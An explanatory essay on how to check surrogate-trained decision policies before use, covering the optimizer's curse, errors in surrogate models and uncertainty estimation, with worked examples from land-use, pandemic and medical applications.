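# Checking a learned decision policy before it is used: uncertainty estimates, readable rules and inspection by decision makers

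## A policy found by search, and what can be wrong with it

A learned decision policy is a function that takes a description of a situation and returns an action. A computer procedure finds the function by trial, instead of a person writing it. Researchers have built such policies to choose treatments for patients, time school closures in an epidemic, dose chlorine in water pipes and divide land between forest, crops and pasture. The policy is often a neural network, a formula with hundreds or millions of adjustable numbers called weights, and the weights give almost no idea of what the network will recommend. Anyone responsible for the recommendations needs a way to check the policy before acting on it.

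The context is the situation a decision maker faces, the action is what they do in it, and the outcome is what follows. For a doctor, the context is a description of the patient, the action is a choice of medication, and the outcomes are the patient's health, the side effects and the cost.

Hospitals, firms and governments hold large records of what somebody did and what came of it. These records do not show the best action, so a programmer cannot train a policy on them by giving it the right answer each time, as one would train a network to recognise cats. The alternative is policy search, which generates many candidate policies, scores them, keeps the best and makes new candidates from those. Scoring medical policies in the real world would mean trying thousands of mostly bad treatment plans on patients. Most applications therefore score candidates with a surrogate, a model learned from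 past records that predicts the outcome of an action.

### Evolutionary Surrogate-assisted Prescription

Francon, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Reinforcement Learning through Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription*, turned this idea into a general method, usually shortened to ESP. Most of them worked at Cognizant, an information technology company. ESP has two models. The first, which they call the Predictor, is the surrogate. It takes a context C and an action A and returns predicted outcomes:

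P_d(C, A) = O′

Training adjusts this model until its predictions O′ lie as close as possible to the outcomes O in the records. The second model, the Prescriptor, is the policy. It takes a context and returns an action:

P_s(C) = A

The search looks for the policy with the highest total of O′_j(C_i, A_i), summed over all contexts i and all kinds of outcome j, where A_i is the action the policy chooses in context C_i. The prime means that the outcome is predicted by the surrogate. Real outcomes affect the search only through the records used to train the surrogate.

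The search imitates natural selection. In the standard set-up of Francon and colleagues, a population of 100 networks starts with random weights, and the surrogate scores each one. The best tenth pass unchanged into the next generation. Each of the other networks in that generation combines the weights of two good parents, with about one weight in ten randomly altered. After some generations, the user applies the best policy in the real world, adds the new contexts, actions and outcomes to the records, retrains the surrogate and repeats the cycle.

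*From Prediction to Prescription* (Miikkulainen, Francon and colleagues, 2020) used the method to propose school closures, workplace closures and other restrictions against COVID-19. According to *Neuroevolution of Behavior*, a draft textbook chapter, that work informed a few actual decisions, including the reopening of schools in Iceland in autumn 2021. More recently, *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026) applies the method to drinking water.

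### The land-use policy

In the best-documented recent example, Young, Francon and colleagues evolved policies that recommend how to change the use of a piece of land so that it releases less carbon or absorbs more (*Discovering Effective Policies for Land-Use Planning with Neuroevolution*, 2023). Their work was the first application of Project Resilience, a volunteer effort to build public decision tools. The ITU, a United Nations agency, hosts the project.

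Their land data cover the globe in cells a quarter of a degree on a side, roughly 28 kilometres at the equator. For every cell and year, the data give the share of land under each of eight uses: primary forest and other primary vegetation (which people have never disturbed), secondary forest and other secondary vegetation (regrowing after disturbance), crops, managed pasture, grazed rangeland, and towns. The emissions figures are not measurements but results from a simulation called BLUE, which calculates the carbon that soil and plants gain or lose when land changes use. BLUE is too slow to run for every candidate in a search, so the team trained a neural network, the surrogate, to approximate its results. They used about 39 million records from 1851 to 2011 for training and 2.4 million from 2012 to 2021 for testing.

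The policy takes twelve numbers as its context: the eight land shares plus latitude, longitude, cell area and year. It returns new shares for five of the eight uses. Primary forest, other primary vegetation and towns stay as they are, because primary forest can't be replanted and other people are responsible for city planning. The network is tiny by current standards, with fewer than 300 weights.

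The search scores each policy on two objectives. It tries to minimize the predicted emissions from the change, in tonnes of carbon per hectare, and the share of land changed, which is a rough stand-in for cost. The emissions figure counts all the carbon of the following decades in the year of the change. Suppose a cell has 40% crops, 30% pasture, 10% rangeland, 10% secondary forest, 5% primary forest and 5% town. If the policy changes this to 25% crops, 20% pasture and 35% secondary forest and leaves the rest as it was, secondary forest gains 25 percentage points from crops and pasture, so the share of land changed is 25%. The surrogate then predicts the emissions.

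These objectives conflict. Turning nearly everything into forest gives the lowest emissions but changes the most land, while leaving all land as it is does nothing to reduce emissions. The search therefore returns a set of policies, called a Pareto front. A policy belongs to the front if no other policy found does at least as well on both objectives and better on one. The decision maker must choose among them by deciding how much land change to accept for each tonne of carbon saved.

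The evolved policies in the middle of the front look good. Young and colleagues compared one of them with two hand-written rules that convert land to secondary forest up to a fixed limit. The rules changed 19.8% of the land on average and reached predicted emissions of −12 and −14 tonnes per hectare (negative numbers mean that the land absorbs carbon). The evolved policy changed 19.7% and reached −18. But it beat the better rule on both objectives at once in only 1 of 24,204 cells. Its overall advantage came from making a few very large changes where they absorb the most carbon, instead of moderate changes everywhere. This is a useful insight if the surrogate's predictions for very large changes are accurate.

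### Four kinds of error

Such a policy can go wrong if that condition does not hold, or in three other ways. The differences matter because a check that is good at revealing one problem can miss the rest.

A *prediction error* occurs when the surrogate predicts the outcome of an action incorrectly. Young and colleagues found an example while choosing their surrogate. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, had the lowest average error on the global test records, at 0.045 tonnes per hectare against 0.050 for the neural network. But when the team tested complete conversions of a cell from one use to another, the random forest predicted small effects for all of them, because such changes are rare or absent in the records. This is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was fitted on and the cases it is applied to. Policy search tends to produce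 it, since candidate policies can include actions that nobody has taken. The team chose the neural network instead. To show that it handles large changes, they found that its predictions mostly match BLUE's on whether a conversion releases or absorbs carbon and on which conversions are better. This is weaker evidence than a match on the amounts would be.

Some prediction errors do no harm. The same network greatly overestimated the carbon that farming would release in the Great Victoria Desert, northern Africa and northeastern Siberia. In the land data, those regions are almost entirely primary vegetation, which the policy is not allowed to change, so the error can hardly affect its recommendations.

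A *causal error* is harder to see, because here the surrogate fits the records well and the records themselves mislead about what causes what. *Neuroevolution of Behavior* is open about the source of the problem: these surrogates model statistical correlations between contexts, actions and outcomes, and do not simulate the processes underneath. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, and the records leave out how sick each patient was:

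| Patients | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 45 of 90 (50%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Mild | 9 of 10 (90%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| All | 54 of 100 (54%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |

The drug helps both groups. A surrogate trained only on the bottom row will predict that the drug cuts recovery by 21 points, and a policy evolved on that surrogate will withhold it. Testing the surrogate on further records from the same hospital would not reveal the error, since they contain the same pattern.

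The pandemic work had a version of this problem. Governments tighten restrictions when infections are climbing, so a naive model could predict that restrictions increase infections. The designers prevented this by building the surrogate so that stricter measures could never raise its predicted case numbers. In the land-use system, BLUE computes emissions directly from land-use changes, so no hidden third factor can confuse the two, but the surrogate inherits any errors in how BLUE represents the real effect. For instance, BLUE assumes the carbon stocks of the recent past and leaves out fires, droughts and the effects of a warmer climate, so a new forest that burns down in 2040 would still count as a success.

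An *omitted objective* is an outcome that matters but that the search was not set up to optimize. Neither land-use objective accounts for food, and the evolved policies took most of their new forest from cropland, so following them could cause shortages even if the predictions were perfect. Young and colleagues saw this and ran the search again with the change in cropland as a third objective. Some of the resulting policies still beat the better hand-written rule on all three objectives, so in this case the omission was easy to fix once somebody had noticed it. The difficult part is noticing such omissions. Using the share of land changed as an objective also assumes that every hectare costs the same to change, and a global average does not show whether most of the disruption falls on a few regions.

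Finally, a policy can be wrong in an *unexamined situation*. It returns an action for every possible context, including those that no person has looked at and that hardly affect its score. The land-use search scored candidates on a random 1% of the training records, about 390,000 of them. If an absurd recommendation for one record makes the result 50 tonnes per hectare worse than it should be, the average changes by roughly 0.0001 tonnes per hectare, which is too little for evolution to select against. The surrogate may well predict the bad outcome correctly, but averaging hides it, and nobody notices until the policy is used on a cell of that type.

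Several of these problems can affect the same recommendation. For example, a recommendation to convert a large farming district to forest in a single step might be based on an overestimate of the carbon absorbed, leave out the lost harvest, and concern a kind of district that nobody inspected.

### What it means to catch an error

Here, an action is faulty when the people responsible would refuse to take it if they knew its actual consequences. This definition covers all four kinds of error and excludes mistakes in the surrogate that never change a decision. A check catches an error when it flags a faulty action or a policy that produces faulty actions. It can fail by missing a faulty action or policy, or by raising a false alarm about a sound one.

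Suppose a policy makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them faulty, and a check flags 90, of which 40 are faulty. The check finds 80% of the errors and wrongly flags only about 5% of the 950 sound recommendations. But those 50 false alarms are more than half of what it flags, and a busy official may soon stop reading the flags. A check that flagged all 1,000 would find every error and be useless, so a claim that a method "finds errors" means little without the number of false alarms. Working out either number requires knowing which recommendations were faulty. That knowledge is scarce for a policy nobody has used yet, so some researchers put faults into policies on purpose and see who finds them.

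Checking before use also differs from monitoring during use. ESP's cycle of applying a policy, collecting the results and retraining is a form of monitoring, and Francon and colleagues rely on it. They warn that a surrogate can introduce false optima, policies that look best only because the surrogate mispredicts their results, so they alternate between the surrogate and trials in the real task. They tested ESP on a video game and a pole-balancing exercise, where a failed trial does no harm.

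The value of monitoring depends on how quickly outcomes arrive and whether the damage can be undone. The pandemic team retrained its models daily from May 2020 to December 2022 and could check predictions against case numbers within weeks. But the models predicted poorly for the omicron variant, which spread almost everywhere at once and left no time to learn from the countries it reached first. The carbon effects of changes in land use take decades to appear in full. By the time monitoring exposed a bad policy, forest would already have replaced the farms or failed to grow, so nearly all the useful checking has to happen before the policy is used.

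### The three parts ESP's authors propose

For that purpose, the ESP researchers propose three additions to the two basic models. *Neuroevolution of Behavior* names them together, and Miikkulainen's lecture slides, *Neural Networks for Decision AI*, list them under "Trustworthiness" for the pandemic system.

- An uncertainty model puts an interval around each predicted outcome. It answers the question: how far off might this prediction be?
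- Readable rules, of the form "if these conditions hold, take this action", replace the neural network or imitate it. They answer: what does the policy do, and which features of the situation does that depend on?
- A scratchpad lets the decision maker change the recommended action and see the outcome the surrogate predicts for the change. It answers: what if we did something else?

Shahrzad, Hodjat and Miikkulainen (2022), in *EVOTER*, add that the surrogate's predicted outcomes alone already explain to a user why the policy recommends an action. This is a weak reason to trust the recommendation, since the search selected the policy for doing well on those same predictions. The scratchpad has a similar limit. It takes its numbers from the same surrogate, so if the surrogate is wrong, a user who explores alternatives may be reassured by its mistaken predictions.

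So far, the land-use system has only the scratchpad, which is a public web demo. Young and colleagues had an uncertainty method in their software but did not use it in the study, and they left evolving rule sets for land use to future work.

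## Why the search makes its winner look better than it is

A candidate can win a policy search because it is good or because errors in its score happen to favour it, and the winner of a large search usually has some of both. Its score is therefore too high on average, even if the scoring method favours no candidate in advance. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name in decision analysis, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. The effect is closely related to the winner's curse in bidding, where the builder who wins a contract with the lowest bid is often the one who most underestimated the costs.

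### The size of the curse

Suppose 100 policies each have a true value of zero, and each policy's score is its true value plus an independent error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the 100 averages about 2.5, so the winner is overrated by about 2.5 on average. With 10,000 policies, the figure is about 3.9. The effect is substantial even with few options. Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, quoted in the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, gives an average overestimate of about 0.85 for three options and about 2 for thirty.

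A surrogate has such errors because its makers fitted it to a limited sample of records, and another sample would have given slightly different predictions. An evolutionary search with 100 networks and 100 generations scores up to 10,000 candidates. Most of them descend from the same few parents, so their errors are similar, and noise will inflate the winner's score by less than 3.9.

Real differences between the candidates also reduce the overrating. Smith and Winkler simulated three alternatives with evenly spaced true values. When the gap between neighbours is one standard deviation of the error, the best alternative wins 73% of the time and the average overrating is 0.54. When the gap is two standard deviations, the best wins 92% of the time and the overrating is 0.21. These numbers come from their 2007 correction. A simulation error in the original paper had given overratings of 0.22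 and 0.05, which made the overrating seem to shrink much faster than it does.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the curse is an optimistic estimate, not a bad choice. If all the scores are equally noisy, the policy with the highest score is still the best bet. But people also use the score to decide whether to adopt the policy at all, and an inflated score can do harm in that decision.

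### Shrinking the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian: combine each score with what one knew beforehand about how much the candidates differ. If the true values and the errors are both normally distributed, the correction is

corrected value = mean + [true variance / (true variance + error variance)] × (score − mean)

Suppose the candidates' true success rates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 4. The variances are 9 and 16, so true differences account for 9/25, or 0.36, of the variance in scores. The scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, so the best of 100 averages 50 + 2.5 × 5 = 62.5%. Its corrected value is 50 + 0.36 × 12.5 = 54.5%, which is 4.5 points above the average candidate instead of 12.5. If the policies are all equally good, the true variance is zero and the correction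 removes the winner's whole advantage.

The correction can also change which candidate is chosen. Suppose another candidate scores only 60%, but with an error of 1 point instead of 4. Its fraction is 9/10 and its corrected value is 59%, so it should replace the apparent winner.

The two variances are hard to find because the scores give only their total, and splitting it requires knowing separately how large the errors are. Mudd and four co-authors (2025) address a version of this problem in online experiments, where a company tests many changes to a website and keeps those that seem to work. They give each experiment its own shrinkage factor, so the result depends less on prior assumptions about the spread of true effects. The formula above also assumes that the errors average zero. If a surrogate overestimates the value of a whole class of actions, shrinking towards the mean will not reliably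 correct it.

### Exploitation of the surrogate

A policy search tends to find such classes of action. Suppose the true benefit of a drug at dose d is 10d − d², which peaks at 25 at dose 5 and then falls. Doctors have given only doses 1, 2 and 3, with benefits of 9, 16 and 21. A straight line fitted to these records is never off by more than 0.7 and accounts for 99% of the variation. A search that can choose any dose up to 10 will choose 10, where the line predicts a benefit of 63 but the true benefit is zero.

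This error is not random. A million more records of the same three doses would not move the line, and scoring the policy again would give the same 63. Researchers call this model exploitation, although the search only keeps whatever scores best and does not target the surrogate's mistakes. The largest mistakes are often in regions with little data. *Diversity By Design* (2025) describes the same pattern in computer-aided design, where surrogates can overestimate designs unlike any in their data.

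Random errors are much less of a problem than fixed ones. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a standard method that improves a policy step by step in a learned simulator. It proves that if the errors in the rewards average zero, the steps still point in the right direction on average, and more simulated runs reduce the extra scatter. More runs don't reduce a fixed error like the one at dose 10.

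People who train policies in learned simulators have known about this problem for years. *Dream-MPC* (2026) cites a 2018 paper by Clavera and colleagues on policies that exploit a model's inaccuracies and may do badly in reality despite high predicted scores. In 2019, Janner and colleagues kept their simulated runs short and started each from a real state, which *Physical AI* (2026) presents as a useful compromise because longer runs let errors build up. The problem persists in robotics. According to *WoVR* (2026), errors in a learned simulator can accumulate until it shows events that look plausible but are physically wrong, and even signals success when the robot has failed the task.

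The gap between predicted and actual results isn't always large. *Dream-MPC* compares the two on the task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, with ten test runs for each of three training runs, and finds only small differences. This is probably because the method predicts only a short way ahead and makes a new plan at every step based on what actually happened, which corrects its errors, but a policy that converts farmland to forest gets no such correction.

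Francon and colleagues found that a surrogate can also help, since some policies they evolved with ESP generalized better than policies evolved directly in the task. They attribute this to the policy evolving against a series of retrained surrogates, so that the quirks of each partly average out. This benefit depends on repeated trials in the real task.

In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated assigning refugees to cities so that as many as possible find work. They matched the simulation closely to a real programme, but built it so that no policy could do better than random assignment. The standard procedure, which learns a model from records, optimizes against it and then uses a model to evaluate the result, still produced estimated employment gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real refugee data, made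 in much the same way, range from 22% to 75%.

The simulation shows how large an illusory gain the procedure can produce, but not how much of the published gains was illusory. After Bastani and colleagues privately shared their criticism, one of the refugee-matching teams made new estimates that do not rely on a predictive model, and these also showed gains. So a policy can be good even when the first evidence for it was worthless. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from a learned policy, 53 had estimated the gains with a model.

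### A policy predicted to succeed 99% of the time

Shahrzad and colleagues evolved rule sets that recommend medication for hospital patients with diabetes, using records from ten years of care at 130 American hospitals. They trained a neural network on about 66,000 cases to serve as the surrogate, then evolved 100 rule sets against it for 40 generations. The surrogate put about 80% of test cases in the correct one of three groups: not readmitted, readmitted within 30 days, and readmitted later.

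For the best rule set, the surrogate predicted that 99% of patients would go home and not be readmitted. In the records, 78% of patients went home and 60% were not readmitted, so at most 60% did both. Shahrzad and colleagues conclude that the evolved policies performed much better than the actual prescriptions, but they report no test of this outside the surrogate.

These figures do not prove that the policy is bad. A surrogate with 80% accuracy can still predict the total number of readmissions correctly if its errors in each direction balance. But here 99% of the predictions are favourable, so nearly all the mistakes must be optimistic. If one favourable prediction in five were wrong, the true rate of favourable outcomes would be about 79%. It could be much lower, because the 80% applies to treatments that doctors actually chose, and the policy may match patients with drugs that similar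 patients rarely received. It is also very unlikely that a change of medication would prevent almost every readmission, because many other things send people back to hospital.

The method of counting the surrogate's predictions could also inflate the number. If 100 patients each have a 60% chance of avoiding readmission whatever drug they take, a surrogate that outputs the most likely group for each patient will predict "not readmitted" for all 100, although about 40 will return. Shahrzad and colleagues do not say whether their 99% counts most likely groups or averages probabilities. They also do not report what the same surrogate predicts for the treatments the doctors gave, which would be the most useful comparison. If that figure were 95%, most of the apparent improvement over 60% would come from the surrogate rather than the policy.

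The no-readmission rate rose from about 29% to 49% during the search, and it is unclear how this fits with the 99%. In the published scoring, a patient who is not readmitted earns 1 point, one readmitted within 30 days earns 0, and one readmitted later earns −1. A policy therefore scores higher when a patient returns within 30 days than when the patient returns later. Unless this is a misprint, the objective is wrong, and correcting for the optimizer's curse would not reveal the error.

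### Remedies and their limits

One could score the winner on a second surrogate, fitted to separate records. This works well against random errors, because the errors that helped the winner rank first do not carry over, so the second score is right on average. However, it leaves less data for each step. According to Bastani and colleagues, the most effective version splits the records into four parts, two for fitting the surrogates, one for the search and one for the final evaluation. The second surrogate also has to stay out of the selection. If someone scores twenty finalists on it and picks the best, the winner's score will again be too high on average, though by less.

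A second surrogate of the same type may not protect against systematic errors. Another straight line, fitted to other patients who took doses 1 to 3, will also predict a benefit of about 63 at dose 10. Bastani and colleagues prove the general point with constructed examples. In one, the model is accurate on test data, the past treatments were random, the model is of a type that can represent the truth, and a separate model does the evaluation, yet the predicted gain can be arbitrarily large when the policy brings no real gain. The cause is regularization, a standard technique that pulls a model's predictions towards zero where it has little data. This does little harm to predictions for past decisions but can badly distort those for the decisions a new policy would make. A second surrogate of a different type is more informative, because it may extrapolate differently. If the two disagree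 about the winner, there is good reason to be suspicious, but they can also agree and both be wrong.

A less demanding remedy is to judge each candidate by the average score of the candidates that closely resemble it. Shahrzad and colleagues mention this as a way to choose a winner that will hold up on new cases. If nine similar policies are equally good and their errors are independent, the error of their average is a third as large, and an overrating of 2.5 falls to about 0.8. In practice, similar policies recommend similar actions and are scored by the same surrogate, so their scores share many errors that averaging does not remove. The method also assumes that similar candidates perform similarly. That is doubtful for rule sets, because adding or removing a single condition can change the results a lot, as Shahrzad and colleagues note.

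The remaining approach is to change the search to avoid uncertain predictions. The simplest version subtracts a penalty from each score, for example twice the estimated error. If dose 10 has a predicted benefit of 63 with an error of 30, its score falls to 3, while dose 3, with a predicted benefit of 21 and an error of 1, scores 19. The search now picks dose 3, which is safe, but the best dose is actually 5. A heavier penalty keeps the policy closer to what people have already done, so it sacrifices more of the improvement the search was meant to find.

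*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) works out this trade-off mathematically for cases where the chance of each past treatment is known. Its search method balances a policy's expected gain against the chance that a later statistical test will confirm that gain. The policy most likely to pass the test stays close to past practice and makes a small improvement with little uncertainty. Any further increase in expected gain makes confirmation less likely, so the decision maker has to choose how much risk to take.

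Any such penalty needs an estimate of each prediction's error, and that estimate can be wrong in the same places as the prediction. A common method is to train several models and measure how much they disagree. With plenty of records, ten straight lines fitted to different samples of the patients who took doses 1 to 3 would nearly coincide, even at dose 10. The estimated error and the penalty there would both be tiny, so the search would again choose a dose whose benefit the lines overestimate by 63.

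## How uncertain the predicted outcomes are

An uncertainty estimate, whether a single number or an interval, can serve as a penalty during the search and later help decision makers choose which recommendations to examine first. Both uses require the estimate to be large where the surrogate is wrong. It can instead be small there, as when the straight lines agree on a false benefit at dose 10.

### Chance and lack of data

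A prediction is uncertain partly because of chance (aleatoric uncertainty) and partly because of a lack of data (epistemic uncertainty). Suppose a drug cures 60% of patients, and nothing in the records distinguishes the patients it will cure. An estimate of the cure rate has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points after 100 patients and 0.49 points after 10,000. By then little epistemic uncertainty remains, but the next patient still has a 60% chance of a cure, and more records of the same kind can't make that outcome easier to predict.

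If uncertainty about an outcome comes mainly from chance, the decision maker knows the odds and can decide whether to accept them. If it comes mainly from a lack of data, the odds themselves are in doubt, which is a reason to collect more data or choose a more familiar action.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, follows Abbas and colleagues in adding model inadequacy, which means that the type of model used cannot represent the truth. The straight line for the drug doses is an example, since more records of the same doses would not correct it.

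### Calibration and coverage

Coverage is the share of cases in which the true outcome falls inside the stated interval. An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if its coverage matches its stated level, so that 90% intervals, for example, contain the true outcome 90% of the time. Many methods give a standard deviation instead of an interval. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 68% of outcomes should lie within one standard deviation of the prediction and about 95% within two.

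The width of the intervals matters as well as their coverage. An interval from minus a million to plus a million tonnes of carbon would cover every outcome but be too wide to be useful. Coverage is also an average, so it can be high overall but low for some kinds of decision. Suppose a policy makes 900 small changes in land use, where the intervals cover 97% of outcomes, and 100 very large changes, where they cover only 27%. Overall coverage is still 90%.

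Error estimates can also be too large or too small and still rank cases correctly. If every stated error is a tenth of the true error, coverage will be very low, but the recommendations with the largest stated errors are still the ones to check first. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the stated errors rank the actual errors, and is 1 when a larger stated error always goes with a larger actual error and around 0 when the two are unrelated.

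### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of surrogates trained on the same task. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formulas for turning their disagreement into an uncertainty estimate. For M surrogates f_1 to f_M, a context C and an action A:

μ(C, A) = (1/M) × Σ f_m(C, A)

u(C, A) = (1/M) × Σ [f_m(C, A) − μ(C, A)]²

The average μ is the prediction, and the variance u is the uncertainty estimate. Suppose five surrogates predict −16, −17, −18, −19 and −20 tonnes of carbon per hectare for a change in land use. The average is −18 and the standard deviation (the square root of u) is 1.4. If they had predicted −5, −12, −18, −25 and −30, the average would still be −18, but the standard deviation would be 8.9.

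The surrogates differ because each starts from different random weights or learns from a different sample of the records. Where there are many records, training on them makes the surrogates' predictions nearly the same, but elsewhere the predictions can diverge. *UNIQ* (2026), which presents a method for training policies from records, describes low disagreement on familiar cases and high disagreement on unfamiliar ones as the desired behaviour.

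However, the surrogates' predictions diverge only if the models extrapolate differently. A hundred random forests trained on the land-use records would probably all predict small effects for the complete conversion of a cell. A forest and a neural network give very different predictions for such conversions, so an ensemble containing both would have shown that the predictions were uncertain. Young and colleagues suggest combining linear models, forests and networks in future work, although their aim is to improve accuracy.

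### RIO

For ESP, the proposed uncertainty method is RIO, short for Residual Input-Output kernel. Qiu, Meyerson and Miikkulainen, in *Quantifying Point-Prediction Uncertainty in Neural Networks via Residual Estimation* (2019), designed it to work with a network that somebody has already trained. It leaves the network alone and models its residuals, the differences between the true outcomes and the predictions:

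r_i = y_i − ŷ_i

Here y_i is the true outcome in record i and ŷ_i is the network's prediction. RIO fits a Gaussian process to these residuals. This is a statistical model in which similar cases tend to have similar values, and a function called a kernel defines how similar two cases are. RIO's kernel adds a part for the network's inputs x (for a surrogate, the context and action) to a part for its output:

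k(i, j) = k_in(x_i, x_j) + k_out(ŷ_i, ŷ_j)

The output part helps when the errors depend on the prediction itself, for example if the network usually overshoots when it predicts a large effect. For a new case, marked with a star, the expected residual and its variance are:

r̂* = k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ r

v* = k(*, *) − k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k*

K contains the similarities between all pairs of records, k* contains the similarities between the new case and each record, r contains the known residuals, σ² is the noise variance, and I is the identity matrix. The corrected prediction is ŷ* + r̂*. An interval for an actual outcome uses the variance v* + σ², because the outcome also varies by chance.

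With a single record, the formulas reduce to ordinary arithmetic. Suppose the record's residual is 5, the noise variance is 4, and each part of the kernel has a maximum of 8, so two identical cases have a similarity of 16. If the new case is identical to the record, the correction is 16/20 × 5 = 4 and the variance is 16 − 16²/20 = 3.2. The table gives the standard deviation before adding noise.

| What the new case shares with the record | Correction | Standard deviation |
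|---|---|---|
| Inputs and predicted outcome | 4 | 1.8 |
| Predicted outcome only | 2 | 3.6 |
| Neither | 0 | 4.0 |

The uncertainty rightly grows as the new case becomes less like the training data. Qiu and colleagues tested RIO on twelve real-world datasets and reported that its uncertainty estimates were reliable and that its corrections made the networks' predictions more accurate. Those tests split the data randomly or used the data providers' own splits, so they provide little evidence of how RIO performs when the test data are deliberately chosen to differ from the training data.

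The last row of the table also shows that, with the standard kernels, the standard deviation can never exceed 4 in this example, however unusual the new case is. That limit comes from fitting the kernel to the residuals in the records, so RIO can hardly estimate an error much larger than those already seen. The straight line's residuals are small at doses 1 to 3, so a typical fit would give an interval of about one point either way at dose 10, where the line's prediction is wrong by 63 points.

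### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction puts an interval around the predictions of any model and comes with a guarantee of coverage. Suppose the land-use team wants 90% intervals and keeps 99 records out of the surrogate's training. It would then:

1. calculate the surrogate's absolute error on each of the 99 records,
2. sort the errors from smallest to largest,
3. take the 90th, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90, and
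4. use that error, say 3 tonnes, as the half-width of every interval.

For a new prediction of −12 tonnes, the interval runs from −15 to −9. The guarantee depends on the new case coming from the same source as the 99 others. If it does, its error is equally likely to take any place when all 100 errors are ranked by size, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee does not require an accurate surrogate or normally distributed errors, but an inaccurate surrogate produces wide intervals.

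The argument relies on exchangeability, which means that reordering the 100 cases would not change their joint probability. The 90% coverage is an average over possible sets of 99 calibration records, and the actual coverage varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

In this simple form, every case gets an interval of the same width. A common variation divides each calibration error by an uncertainty estimate, such as an ensemble's standard deviation, and finds the 90th of the resulting ratios. The interval for a new case is that ratio times the new case's own standard deviation. *UNIQ* uses conformal rescaling because how much an ensemble's members disagree depends on the task.

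### A new policy changes the cases

A new policy breaks exchangeability by choosing actions that are rare in the records. Suppose the 99 calibration records consist of 90 small changes in land use, with errors of up to 3 tonnes, and 9 large changes, with errors of 5 to 20 tonnes. The 90th smallest error is 3 tonnes, so the 90% interval is ±3 tonnes. If the new policy makes large changes half the time, this interval will cover nearly all its small changes and none of its large ones, and coverage will drop to about 50%. The search makes this worse because it tends to select actions whose benefits the surrogate overestimates.

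Weighted conformal prediction weights each calibration case by how common such cases are under the new policy relative to the records. If the contexts stay the same, the weight is the policy's chance of taking that action in that context, divided by the chance that past decision makers took it. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, credit Tibshirani and colleagues with proving that this restores valid coverage when the weights are known and the same inputs still lead to the same outcomes.

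In the example, large changes go from about 10% of decisions to 50%, so each gets a weight of 5. Small changes go from about 90% to 50%, so each gets a weight of 0.56. The weights of the small changes add up to 50 and those of the large changes to 45. A new large change adds 5, for a total of 100. To be safe, the method treats the new case's unknown error as infinite. It then adds up the weights in order of error, smallest first, until they reach 90, which happens at the eighth of the nine large changes. If the error there is 18 tonnes, the interval widens from ±3 to ±18 tonnes. This reflects the uncertainty accurately, but the interval may be too wide to support a decision.

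This repair needs past cases with decisions like the policy's. Suppose only 1% of past changes were large and the policy makes only large changes. The single large change among the 99 records then gets a weight of 100, the new case gets 100 and the rest get zero. The new case's error is treated as infinite and carries half the total weight, so the interval is infinitely wide. In effect, the method gives no answer, which Lawal and colleagues call abstaining. No doctor has given dose 10, so there are no past cases to weight for it.

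### From single predictions to a whole policy

To decide whether to adopt a policy, people need the uncertainty of its average result as well as that of each prediction. If every prediction has an error with standard deviation s, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average over N cases has the variance

s² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

Only the term with N shrinks as the number of cases grows. The land-use team tested its policies on 24,204 cells. Suppose each prediction has a standard deviation of 10 tonnes per hectare. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average is 0.06 tonnes. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1, it is 3.2 tonnes, and adding a million cells would make almost no difference. The evolved policy's advantage over the better hand-written rule was 4 tonnes, which would look certain if the errors were independent but doubtful if they were correlated.

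A surrogate's errors are correlated because one set of weights produces all its predictions. The land-use network overestimated carbon release across whole deserts, so averaging over more cells in the same desert would not have reduced the error.

Some shared errors matter less when comparing policies. If the surrogate overestimates all carbon absorption by 20%, the evolved policy's true figure is −15 instead of −18, and the rule's is −11.7 instead of −14. The advantage falls only from 4 tonnes to 3.3. An error confined to very large changes would distort the comparison more, because the evolved policy's advantage depends on those changes and the rule never changes more than 35% of a cell.

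With an ensemble, the whole policy's average should be calculated under each surrogate, and those averages then compared. Suppose five surrogates put the policy at −14, −16, −18, −20 and −22 tonnes. The standard deviation is 2.8, and it includes every error that is shared across cells but differs between surrogates. Taking the disagreement on each cell separately and dividing by the square root of N would lose this information. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) makes the related criticism that methods that penalize uncertain predictions one at a time leave out uncertainty about the simulated world as a whole and its effect on long-term results.

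Errors can also persist over time. The pandemic surrogate of Miikkulainen and colleagues predicts one day at a time and uses each prediction as an input for the next. Suppose such a model is off by about 2% each day. If the errors are independent, the result will be off by roughly 11% after 28 days. If the model is 2% too high every day, the result will be 74% too high.

### Tests of the estimates

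Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets under increasingly severe distribution shift. They began with random splits, then used test cases that were skewed towards one end of a physical variable, such as temperature, but still overlapped with the training data. The hardest tests used cases outside the training conditions, such as concrete older than any in the training data or an engine with a new type of fault.

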